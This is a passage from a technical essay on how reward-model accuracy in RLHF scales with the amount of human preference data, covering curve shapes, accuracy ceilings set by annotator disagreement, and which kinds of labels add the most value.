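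If the power is set so that the slope at 72% matches Anthropic's 1.04 points per doubling, reaching 80% takes about 200 times the data, almost the same as the straight line's 207. The 100% limit alone therefore doesn't invalidate the extrapolation to 80%. A lower limit would, and annotator disagreement imposes one on any test set with human labels.

In this model, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of M. The curve starts almost flat, is steepest at 75% and flattens again towards 100%, so a straight line describes only the middle well.

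### The slow start

Human comparisons are too expensive to collect in the quantities needed to trace the whole curve. A gold reward model can label as many pairs as the experimenter wants, and it always gives the same pair the same label. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held out 10% for testing. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of the rest.

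With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a test loss barely better than chance. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether the small datasets had simply given the models too few training updates, the researchers went through the same data four times. The extra passes made no difference to the gold score of the responses the reward model selected, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better, so the models had lacked distinct comparisons rather than updates.

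This is the lower bend of the S, and it is sharper than the Gaussian model would suggest. It also counts against the estimate from Anthropic's formula that the largest model could match the smallest after only about 1,700 comparisons, because that number is below the threshold Gao and colleagues found.

If large models could generally learn preferences from very few examples, larger models should reach the threshold earlier, but in this experiment they did not reach it substantially earlier. This result is tentative because the largest model had 3 billion parameters, none of the models had preference pretraining, and the researchers noted that the result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be an artefact of the setup.

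*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* seems to contradict the other half of the finding. It trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons, and the larger models gained less accuracy from each doubling of the data, not more. An S-shaped curve could produce both results. If a larger model needs fewer comparisons to reach any given accuracy, it starts climbing while the small model is still near the flat start, and later flattens out while the small model is still climbing. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the source of the labels and the measure of success. But it would explain why no single gain per doubling fits all model sizes. The gains in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also varied by dataset and were largest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling depending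 on the model.

In the gold-label experiment, Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same test loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of data and model size produced that loss. Their results only weakly supported this. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could set a target loss and choose the cheapest mix of labels and parameters that reaches it.

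### The square root of the logarithm

Aouad and colleagues covered far more doublings of the data, about nine, with datasets ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

They did not measure accuracy. Each trained reward model picked the best of n responses to 128 new prompts, for n up to 8,192, and the gold model then scored the picks. As n grows, the gold score of the chosen response rises at first and can then fall, because a large enough search turns up responses that the trained model wrongly scores highly. Gao and colleagues had described this rise and fall for best-of-n sampling with the formula

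gold reward = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selection has moved the system from its original behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the peak height is α²/(4β). They found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less cleanly with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues therefore looked at the peak directly, taking the best gold score over all values of n for each dataset size.

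For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with noise-free labels, they fitted four curves to ten dataset sizes, each with two free constants.

| Peak reward grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square root of the logarithm comes from the expected maximum of many random draws. Suppose the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of 10 draws is 1.54σ above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.51σ above, the highest of 1,000 is 3.24σ above and the highest of 10,000 is 3.85σ above. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds less than the one before, and for large m the expected distance of the highest of m draws above the mean approaches σ√(2 ln m).

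A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. In this model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so the best possible strategy is to pick the top response among those 2M. The gain is therefore at most roughly σ√(2 ln 2M).

A simple strategy is to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a full ranking. The gain from picking the top response grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. Since the logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of M, this gain is smaller than the cap only by a factor of about √2. The researchers proved that growth has the same form when the labels are noisy. They also showed that the divergence K limits the gain to σ√(2K), so searching harder does not help once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

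The argument fits the experiment less well than you would expect from the R². The test prompts were new, so none of the responses being picked had appeared in a training comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain for such responses. Real reward models do better because they generalize from one response to another, which the theory covers only with a constant for how much different prompts overlap. The gold scores also weren't Gaussian. Their distributions leaned towards low scores for all four prompts that the researchers examined. The argument is better treated as an analogy used to choose a curve than as an explanation of why the curve fits.

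The near-tie between √(log M) and log M was almost unavoidable because the two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Even if accuracy followed the square-root form exactly and the measurements were perfect, a straight line in log M would fit the ten points with an R² of 0.998. Under √(log M), the gain from doubling the data shrinks by only 26% from the first doubling in this range to the last.

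The other settings only partly favour √(log M). It fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger models with noise-free labels. For example, with 4 billion parameters and a different selection method, the R² was 0.970 against 0.963. When the researchers added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly but not significantly better (0.954 against 0.951). Human labels are noisy, so the noisy setting is more relevant, and its results don't clearly favour either form.

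The experiment rules out growth as fast as √M. It could not detect saturation, because none of the four candidate curves levels off.

The low end of the range is also hard to interpret. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and used 600 comparisons per training update. The smallest dataset held two prompts and gave the model a single update, while the largest held 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 updates. Labels, prompt variety and training steps therefore all increased together. The repeated-pass check by Gao and colleagues suggests that training steps alone matter little, but nobody has separated the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts here.

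Even an exact law for peak reward would not describe how accuracy grows. In the Gaussian model, the true quality of the responses a reward model picks keeps rising with n, though more slowly when the correlation ρ is lower. If true quality falls, the reward model is making unusually large errors on the rare responses that a long search finds. Those responses hardly appear among the ordinary held-out pairs used to measure accuracy. Peak reward could therefore keep growing after accuracy had flattened, as the reward model stopped making these errors.

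### More than a million human comparisons

The best large-scale evidence for human labels is the accuracy curve in *Llama 2*, which was still rising at the last weekly batch. The 14 batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091. The full set is therefore 255 times the size of the first batch, or about eight doublings.

Meta's result is good evidence against an early plateau. If gains from human comparisons generally stopped at around 65,000, the most the summarization experiment used, Meta's curve should have been flat for its last four doublings. But Meta published no fitted curve, and "not yet plateaued" is compatible with a straight line, with √(log M) and with a slow approach to a ceiling.

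The comparisons also became harder as the data grew. Meta drew responses from the latest version of its chat model, and as that model improved, annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch. The final helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better and 54.7% of those near-ties. Replacing a tenth of a test set with near-ties, all taken from the "significantly better" pairs, would lower measured accuracy by 2.6 points, which is more than the gain from doubling the data twice at Anthropic's rate.

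Bai and colleagues saw a related effect. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: telling good answers apart may take more skill, the training data had fewer examples of good answers, and good answers' scores are closer together. A reward model can therefore improve while its accuracy on the newest comparisons stays flat.

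The changing data could also have made Meta's curve too steep. The team held out 1,000 examples from each batch and pooled them into its test sets. A reward model trained only on the early batches was therefore tested partly on responses from later chat models, which were unlike those in its training data. Adding a later batch improved accuracy partly because there were more labels and partly because the new labels matched more of the test set. Meta could have separated the two effects by shuffling all 1.4 million comparisons and training on random subsets.

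The near-ties in Meta's helpfulness test also explain why the final model's accuracy on it was only 63.2%. Anthropic's models had far less training data but scored around 72% on a test that left out the closest comparisons.

Later work has used more pairs, but not more judgements of the kind Meta collected. Wang and colleagues trained on ten times as many pairs as Meta, but they derived those pairs from forum votes, and their curves show test loss, not accuracy.

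### Power laws and straight lines

Researchers who study the pretraining of language models usually describe progress with a power law in loss, and some have carried the habit over to reward models. A power law with a floor has the form

loss = L + A·D^(−α),

where L is the lowest loss that more data can reach, and A and α are constants. Each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink steadily. When α is small, they shrink so slowly that a short stretch of the curve looks straight against log D.

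Over a long range, though, a power law in loss can conflict with accuracy that grows with the logarithm of the data. The simplest example is a calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair. If its accuracy is q, its average loss is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The loss falls by 0.042 as accuracy goes from 72% to 76%, and by 0.051 as accuracy goes from 76% to 80%. Steady gains in accuracy would therefore make the loss fall by more with each doubling of the data, while under a power law it falls by less, so at least one description must eventually fail for this model. Real models are more confident about some pairs than others and are not perfectly calibrated, so the two descriptions need not conflict for them.

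*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports smooth power laws that relate loss to model size and computing power. These laws don't include the number of labels, so they don't help settle whether accuracy grows with the logarithm of the data.

A power law can also describe accuracy directly, with accuracy rising towards a ceiling instead of loss falling towards a floor. The table below compares this form with the two logarithmic ones. All four curves start at 72% with 80,000 comparisons and gain 1.04 points from the next doubling, as in Anthropic's formula. The exponents are illustrative, not fitted to data.

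| Form of the accuracy curve | At 160,000 comparisons | At 1.28 million | At 17 million | Growth in labels to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log D | 73.0% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 207 times |
| Straight line in √(log D) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% | about 350 times |
| Power law, α = 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.8% | 78.4% | about 1,400 times |
| Power law, α = 0.2 | 73.0% | 75.4% | 77.3% | out of reach in practice |

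The last curve has a ceiling of 80.03%, so a developer who trusted the straight line would be aiming for a target that is practically unreachable, however much data they collected. Yet over the three doublings before 80,000 comparisons, the curve stays within 0.1 percentage points of a straight line, so an experiment covering only that range could not have distinguished it from log-linear growth.

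With sixteen times the data, at 1.28 million comparisons, the highest and lowest predictions of the four forms differ by only 0.7 points. A test set would need about 13,000 independent pairs for that gap to equal two standard errors, assuming the starting level and slope were known exactly. Meta held out around that many across its 14 batches, but the shift towards near-ties could move accuracy by several times the gap. Telling the forms apart would require a million or more comparisons in random order and one fixed test set drawn from the same pool.

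*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* proposes a less demanding practice, in which anyone who releases a preference dataset reports how much accuracy the full set adds over 10% to 25% of it. That range covers only two to three doublings, so the comparison would give the local slope but not show how the slope changes as the data grows. The local slope is still enough to decide whether doubling the data again is worth the cost.

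## How far annotator disagreement limits accuracy

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and no prediction can match both choices. Accuracy on a test set with human labels therefore has a ceiling below 100%. Experiments that use a gold reward model to label the pairs avoid this ceiling. Studies with human labels usually report how often two annotators agree, which is related to the ceiling but normally lower.

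### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the first response in a pair, and the test label comes from one annotator drawn at random. A predictor that doesn't know who the annotator is can do no better than always picking the more popular response, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Two random annotators agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.8, the best predictor is right 80% of the time, but two annotators agree only 68% of the time, because each picks the less popular response one time in five. A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement rate without any measurement error.

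For a whole test set, the average agreement A puts bounds on the ceiling. Let q be the size of the majority on a pair, so that agreement on that pair is a = q² + (1 − q)². Because 1 − q is never larger than q, a is at most q² + q(1 − q), which equals q. The ceiling on each pair is thus at least as high as the agreement, and the two are equal only when the annotators are unanimous or evenly split. Solving for q gives the other bound:

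q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This curve gets flatter as a rises, so averaging q over pairs with different levels of agreement gives less than the value of the curve at the average agreement. Together,

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If annotators agree 73% of the time, as is typical in the studies below, the ceiling on reward-model accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

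| Test set with 73% agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% evenly split | 73% |
| 20% evenly split, 80% dividing 88 to 12 | 80% |
| 30% unanimous, 70% dividing 74 to 26 | 82% |
| Every pair dividing 84 to 16 | 84% |

Extrapolating Anthropic's helpfulness formula to 80% depends heavily on where the accuracy ceiling is. With a ceiling of 100%, reaching 80% took about 200 times the data in the Gaussian model, matched to the formula's slope at 72%. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every test pair, the same calculation would give more than 2,000 times. With a ceiling of 79%, no amount of data would be enough.

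### Reward models compared with their labellers

The reward model behind InstructGPT had an accuracy close to the rate at which its labellers agreed with one another. The labellers, who ranked four to nine responses to each of the 33,000 training prompts, agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, both to save computation and because they had found that training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

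To test whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular labellers, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating the held-out group and using three random seeds. The model predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%.

These results cover only one model size and one amount of data, so they can't show how accuracy scales. They also can't usefully check another group's scaling curve. For a 6-billion-parameter model, Anthropic's formula predicts 69% accuracy if each of the 33,000 rankings counts as one comparison, and 74% if every ranking is assumed to have the maximum length and each pair in it counts. The observed 72.4% falls between the two, but it would also fall within the range predicted by many steeper or flatter formulas,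 and the test sets differ.

An annotator agreement rate of 72.6% implies an accuracy ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward model could therefore have been near that ceiling or 11 points below it. Multiple labels per comparison would settle the question, but most comparisons had only one because of cost.

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on several kinds of summary pairs and tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on the same kinds. The table compares these results with InstructGPT's and includes the ceilings calculated from the bounds above.

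| Test pairs | Labeller agreement | Possible ceiling | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT responses | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 1.3-billion supervised model | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% | 70.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7-billion supervised model | 70.8% | 70.8–82.2% | 69.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7-billion model after RLHF | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% | 62.3% |
| News summaries, 6.7-billion supervised model | 66.9% | 66.9–79.1% | 66.5% |

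In all five rows, accuracy is within about 2 points of agreement, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. It did so on news even though it had trained only on Reddit summaries. The measurement is rough, though, with a standard error of 4.3 points on the agreement rate. In the two rows where accuracy exceeded agreement, the difference could also be due to chance.

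Despite these matches, another measurement by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the models had not reached their limit. Some pairs had labels from several people, so the researchers could check how often one labeller agreed with the majority of the others. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the agreement was 74.4%, with a standard error of 2 points. Using the majority of the others to predict a labeller's choice would therefore be about 74% accurate, so the ceiling on those pairs must be at least that high. The reward model's accuracy was 70.8%, which leaves a gap of 3 to 4 points, as much as the same project gained from three doublings of the labels. The pairs with several labels may differ from the rest, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

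Annotator disagreement probably also limits accuracy more as responses improve, which would add to the difficulty Meta saw in its later batches. Labellers agreed 10 percentage points less often on pairs from the model after RLHF than on pairs from the supervised model of the same size, and the reward model's accuracy was 7 points lower on the RLHF pairs.

When agreement is measured between two different groups, only the formula's lower bound is valid. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The formula converts this to a ceiling of 63% to 75%, but the true ceiling could be higher. If the crowdworkers always agreed among themselves and the researchers sided with them on 63% of pairs, a perfect predictor of the crowdworkers would be right every time. The reward models' helpfulness accuracy of around 72% is therefore consistent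 with the 63% agreement, since their task was to predict crowdworkers.

Agreement between groups can be higher than agreement within one. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within measurement error, but it would also arise if labellers were more consistent than researchers.

### Noise in training labels and in test labels

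Random disagreement in the training labels slows learning without lowering the final accuracy. If 84% of people prefer one response, a single label is wrong 16% of the time, but over many similar pairs the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. The average label favours the better response by 84 − 16 = 68 points instead of 100. As a rule of thumb, a signal 0.68 times as strong takes 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many labels to learn equally well, which is slightly more than one doubling. At the measured gains of 1.0 to 1.8 points per doubling, noisy training labels would lower accuracy by about 1 to 2 points with the same amount of data, and more data could recover the loss.

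Noise in the test labels has a different effect, because a larger test set only measures the same lowered accuracy more precisely. If every pair has a majority of size q and the model picks the majority's choice on a share s of the pairs, then

measured accuracy = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(s − 1/2).

With q = 0.84, a model with a measured accuracy of 72% picks the majority's choice 82% of the time. If measured accuracy rises by 1 point per doubling, the rate at which the model picks the majority's choice rises by 1.5 points. This is one reason slopes from different datasets are hard to compare.

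In the summarization data, the reward model's measured accuracy was higher when the test labels came from a majority vote than when they came from individual labellers. On news summaries, it was 66.5% against individual labellers and 80.0% against the majority of at least three. The second figure has a standard error of 6.1 points, and only a subset of pairs had several labels, so the true difference could be much smaller. On Reddit summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 70.8% to 72.5%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same effect in text annotation, where language models agreed more closely with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. The average difference was 0.08 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

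Collecting several labels per pair is more worthwhile for a test set than for a training set. If every pair divides annotators 84 to 16, the majority of three labels is right 93% of the time. By the rule of thumb above, a majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels in training but takes three to produce, so it is better to label three new pairs once each. In a test set, the same three labels raise the accuracy ceiling from 84% to 93%. Stiennon and colleagues found that pooling three labels raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per comparison to get through more of them, which was sensible for the training set.

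Anthropic's results also fit the idea that a reward model averages out its labellers' errors. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The evidence is weak, since the standard error on that sample is nearly 3 percentage points and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

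Averaging annotators' labels can't remove errors that the annotators share. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Training on more of these comparisons would make a reward model favour such responses more reliably, which would raise its measured accuracy on a test set labelled by the same people.

Some disagreement also disappears when people take more care. Researchers on the summarization project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase may have come from conformity rather than from catching mistakes, but much of the original disagreement can't have been a fixed difference in taste. A ceiling calculated from quick individual judgements therefore applies only to labels collected that way.

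### Ceilings measured with several annotators per pair

Recent studies that collect several judgements of each pair can estimate the ceiling more directly, but some calculate it wrongly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The experts agreed on 71.4% of judgements and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. A model that writes grading criteria for each query reached 65.7% accuracy on the held-out pairs.

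The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But by the formula, the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice could be as high as 82.7%, and higher still if the test labels are majorities of three. The model may therefore have been 17 points or more below its ceiling, and the agreement rate is not evidence that ambiguous pairs caused most of the error. Agreement was also higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, so a single ceiling leaves out large differences between subjects.

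With a small panel, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and set the ceiling too high. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare pairs of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The same arithmetic applies to text. A small preference model trained on the data reached 61.1% accuracy. The paper compares this with a ceiling of 74.1%, which it describes as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four.

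The paper's formula for the ceiling gives the average share of the five votes that went to the majority. This inflates the result because each designer's own vote helps form the majority. Five people choosing at random would split 3–2 on 62.5% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25% and 5–0 on 6.25%, so the formula would give a ceiling of 68.75% when the true one is 50%. The paper lists 62.5% for the random case, but that is only the chance of a 3–2 split. A second ceiling in the paper, 76.7%, assumes perfect predictions on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and guessing on 3–2 votes. This method also gives 68.75% for random voters.

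The published vote counts allow a fairer calculation. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Now leave out each designer in turn and compare that person's choice with the other four:

- On a unanimous pair, the designer always matches the others.
- On a 4–1 pair, the four in the majority match and the fifth doesn't, which gives 80%.
- On a 3–2 pair, the three in the majority face a 2–2 tie, worth half a match each, and the other two face a majority against them, which gives 30%.

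The weighted average is 60.2%, about 14 points below the published ceiling. If Zhu and colleagues scored their trained model against the five-designer majority, as they did the benchmark's other models, it was already about as accurate as a single designer. Single-designer accuracy is still not the ceiling, because an ideal predictor would do better.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a human ceiling of 76.4% for speech from commercial systems, with fifteen listeners per pair. This is the share of listeners who sided with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. But when the researchers split each panel into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If all pairs were equally contested, that would put the ceiling for predicting one listener at only about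 56%. The 76.4% figure counts some random variation as agreement, because it includes only pairs with lopsided votes, and some votes are lopsided by chance.

The remedy is to estimate the ceiling from one group of annotators and score the model on another. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. It interprets a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, rather than of superhuman performance.

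Text datasets with several judgements per comparison already exist. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trained reward models on four of them, using the share of annotators who preferred each response as the label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested reward models on two of the same sources, measuring their accuracy and how well a small difference in scores identifies pairs on which annotators disagree. A learning curve on data like these, plotted against a ceiling estimated from separate annotators, would show whether accuracy flattens because it is nearing the limit set by annotator disagreement.

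### Differences that one score cannot represent

So far we have treated disagreement as random when discussing the ceiling, but some of it comes from stable differences between people. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labellers compared two summaries of a post about shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose a summary with an inaccurate claim, and three chose an accurate one that missed the gist of the post. We can't tell from one round of votes whether the split would change on another day or whether the four always care more about coverage than the three do.

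A model could predict stable differences between annotators if it were given the annotator's identity. If half of all annotators always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, a reward model with one score per response gets 50% accuracy on pairs that differ only in length, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. A model that also took the annotator's identity as an input could get 100%.

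*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual training procedure as fitting one score to choice probabilities averaged over all annotators, even though each annotator has a separate scale of values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result depends on which people provided the comparisons and on how the loss combines those comparisons, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

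When a reward model gives each response a single score, its best possible accuracy can be lower than the limit set by annotator disagreement on each pair. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z and two-thirds prefer Z to X. A predictor that treats each pair separately can be right 67% of the time. But no set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so a reward model must predict the minority preference on at least one pair. Its best possible accuracy is the average of 67%, 67% and 33%, or 56%.

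Zhu and colleagues looked for such cycles in the designers' majority votes. If five people ranked four designs at random, their majority votes would form a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. The observed rate was lower on all nine criteria, and significantly lower on four. The researchers concluded that the designers had no factions, only a weak shared order with individual noise, but factions can also produce low cycle rates. If three designers shared one ranking and two shared the opposite one, the majority would always follow the three and there would be no cycles. Low cycle rates do suggest that a single score, which is what an ordinary reward model gives each design, can represent the majority's choices fairly well.

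InstructGPT's held-out groups give a rough estimate of how much stable differences between labellers reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower on labellers whose judgements the model had never seen. Rotating the groups makes it unlikely that harder pairs in one group caused the drop, which probably reflects differences in how people judged. At the gains measured elsewhere, one and a half to three doublings of the labels would add 2.8 points, but extra labels from the same people might not recover this loss. All the groups came from the same team of about 40 contractors, who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the loss could well be larger for users who have less in common with the labellers.

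## Which additional labels raise accuracy

Researchers have found that the way comparisons are spread across prompts and the source of the labels can each affect accuracy as much as doubling the number of comparisons several times. The formulas so far leave out both factors and treat every comparison as equally informative. For example, 100,000 comparisons could come from 100,000 prompts, or from fewer than 3,000 prompts with nine ranked responses each. The labels could come from specialists who check every claim or from a language model's quick verdict.

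### Many comparisons from one prompt

When a labeller ranks nine responses, the 36 resulting comparisons are not independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no choices could hold 36 bits. A labeller who misreads one response can get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

The value is lower still in a simple model where the labeller's impression of each response equals its true quality plus an independent error. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. If the labeller instead made 36 separate judgements, each with fresh errors, averaging them would estimate the difference in quality between any two responses with 4.5 times less error variance than the ranking does. The 36 comparisons from the ranking are therefore worth 36/4.5, or 8, separate ones. In general, a ranking of K responses is worth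 K − 1 separate comparisons in this model. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would be worth between 99,000 and 264,000 separate comparisons, compared with the 200,000 to 1.2 million obtained by counting pairs.

All eight still concern one prompt and one person's taste. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a theory in which two properties of a dataset govern how well a model learns from a limited sample. These are the margin, which is roughly how clearly one response beats the other, and connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. A full ranking of nine responses links them as tightly as possible but doesn't link them directly to responses to any other prompt. The reward model has to generalize across prompts, and it presumably does so better after training on many different ones.

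### New prompts or new responses

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared two ways of enlarging a dataset of mathematics problems. They built their reward models from GLM4-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. In the first method, they used all 11,000 questions and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. In the second, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from 1,375 to 11,000. Both methods therefore increased the dataset from 55,000 solutions to 440,000.

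Each reward model picked the best of 4 or 64 answers to each of 500 test questions. For a given dataset size, models trained on more questions consistently beat those trained on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when they picked from 64 answers. Performance rose almost linearly as the researchers added questions, and rose less when they added solutions to the same questions.

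This experiment isolates prompt variety well because it controls for the number of solutions, the base model and the source of the questions. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because each label recorded whether a solution was correct and the reward model learned to classify single solutions instead of comparing pairs. Forty attempts at an easy problem may nearly all be correct and teach the model little, while forty answers to a request for advice could differ in many ways that people care about.

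There is a general reason to expect new prompts to be worth more. Suppose a reward model's remaining error has one part that only new prompts can average out, with variance u², and another that any new response can average out, with variance v². With m prompts and r responses to each, the total error variance is

u²/m + v²/(mr).

Doubling the number of prompts halves both terms, while doubling the number of responses per prompt halves only the second. For a fixed total number of responses, new prompts therefore raise accuracy more than additional responses to existing prompts.

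New prompts are not always the best use of a fixed budget, because someone has to write or collect each one and a labeller has to read it. If a new prompt costs c times as much as judging one more response, the best number of responses per prompt is √(c·v²/u²). For example, if a new prompt costs as much as judging four responses and v² is four times u², the best number is four. Having labellers rank several responses at once can therefore be a sensible way to spend money, even though it makes the count of comparisons misleading.

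*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found the opposite, that extra responses helped more than extra prompts, though it studied language models trained on human preferences, not reward models. Its explanation is that many prompts repeat one another, so their number is a poor measure of their variety. It proposes multiplying the number of prompts by a measure of how much of their content is unique. Hou and colleagues used mathematics problems, where a new question usually differs from the earlier ones. In a collection of everyday requests, another request for a cover letter may add almost nothing. If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible, and prompts need to be counted as carefully as comparisons.

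The longest data curve available, from Aouad and colleagues, reaches 300,000 comparisons but uses only 1,000 prompts. Spreading the same number of labels over 100,000 prompts might well have produced a higher reward, so the curve may understate what 300,000 more varied comparisons could achieve.

### Pairs that are too close or too easy

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparing responses to different prompts helps more when the responses to each prompt are similar in quality. The annotator was a gold reward model. In one setting, it scored ten responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the two middle-ranked ones, so every pair was nearly tied. Adding cross-prompt comparisons made training work much better. When the responses to a single prompt already varied a lot, these comparisons helped less, though they did no evident harm.

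Human labellers would find cross-prompt comparisons strange, since they would have to say whether a recipe is a better answer than a proof. The gold model can make them because it gives every response a number. If it learned from same-prompt pairs, as reward models usually do, its training did not directly set how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. The result is stronger evidence that reward models learn little from near-ties than it is for buying cross-prompt labels.

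Very easy pairs teach the model little for a different reason. A label that matches a confident prediction barely changes the scores. If the model already gives a choice a 98% probability, a label confirming that choice has only 4% of the effect it would have at 50%.

Recent projects choose their pairs accordingly. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains a reward model that writes out its judgements, drew on about 109,000 public pairs, using 50,000 for a first stage of supervised training and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. To select the 5,000, the researchers had the first-stage model judge each pair eight times and kept pairs that it got right between two and six times. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a reward model for programming on pairs in which one solution passes all of a problem's tests and the other fails at least one. Weak tests would let wrong solutions pass and produce false labels, so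 it used 24,000 problems with verified tests. The solutions came from a model partway through reinforcement learning, so their quality varied widely. *CodeScaler* also added pairs in which the rejected solution solved a different problem.

### Small curated sets against large mixtures

In 2024, developers of open reward models began to claim that small, carefully chosen datasets could beat large ones. Two of the best-known small datasets were HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's human-annotated set, and the first Skywork-Reward set, with 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores for models trained on these datasets and for many competing models.

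Training on 80,000 selected pairs can work about as well as training on 700,000 pooled ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 80,000 pairs in the first Skywork set scored 93.1 on RewardBench, the benchmark that most developers used at the time. FsfairX, a reward model trained on 700,000 pairs pooled from eight sources, scored 84.7. On the other six benchmarks, the Skywork model averaged 65.1 and FsfairX 64.6, so nearly all of the Skywork model's advantage was on RewardBench. The two models also started from different versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, so even the half-point difference may not come from the data.

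Results for HelpSteer2 depend heavily on the base model. A 70-billion-parameter model from the HelpSteer2 team's follow-up work scored 93.9 on RewardBench and averaged 71.6 over seven benchmarks. Skywork's researchers used their standard recipe to train a reward model of at most 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, and it scored 83.7 and averaged 63.6. The HelpSteer2 team had also collected a new kind of label for the follow-up work, so the base model may not account for the whole gap. Still, a high score is weak evidence about a small dataset if the model trained on it is very large.

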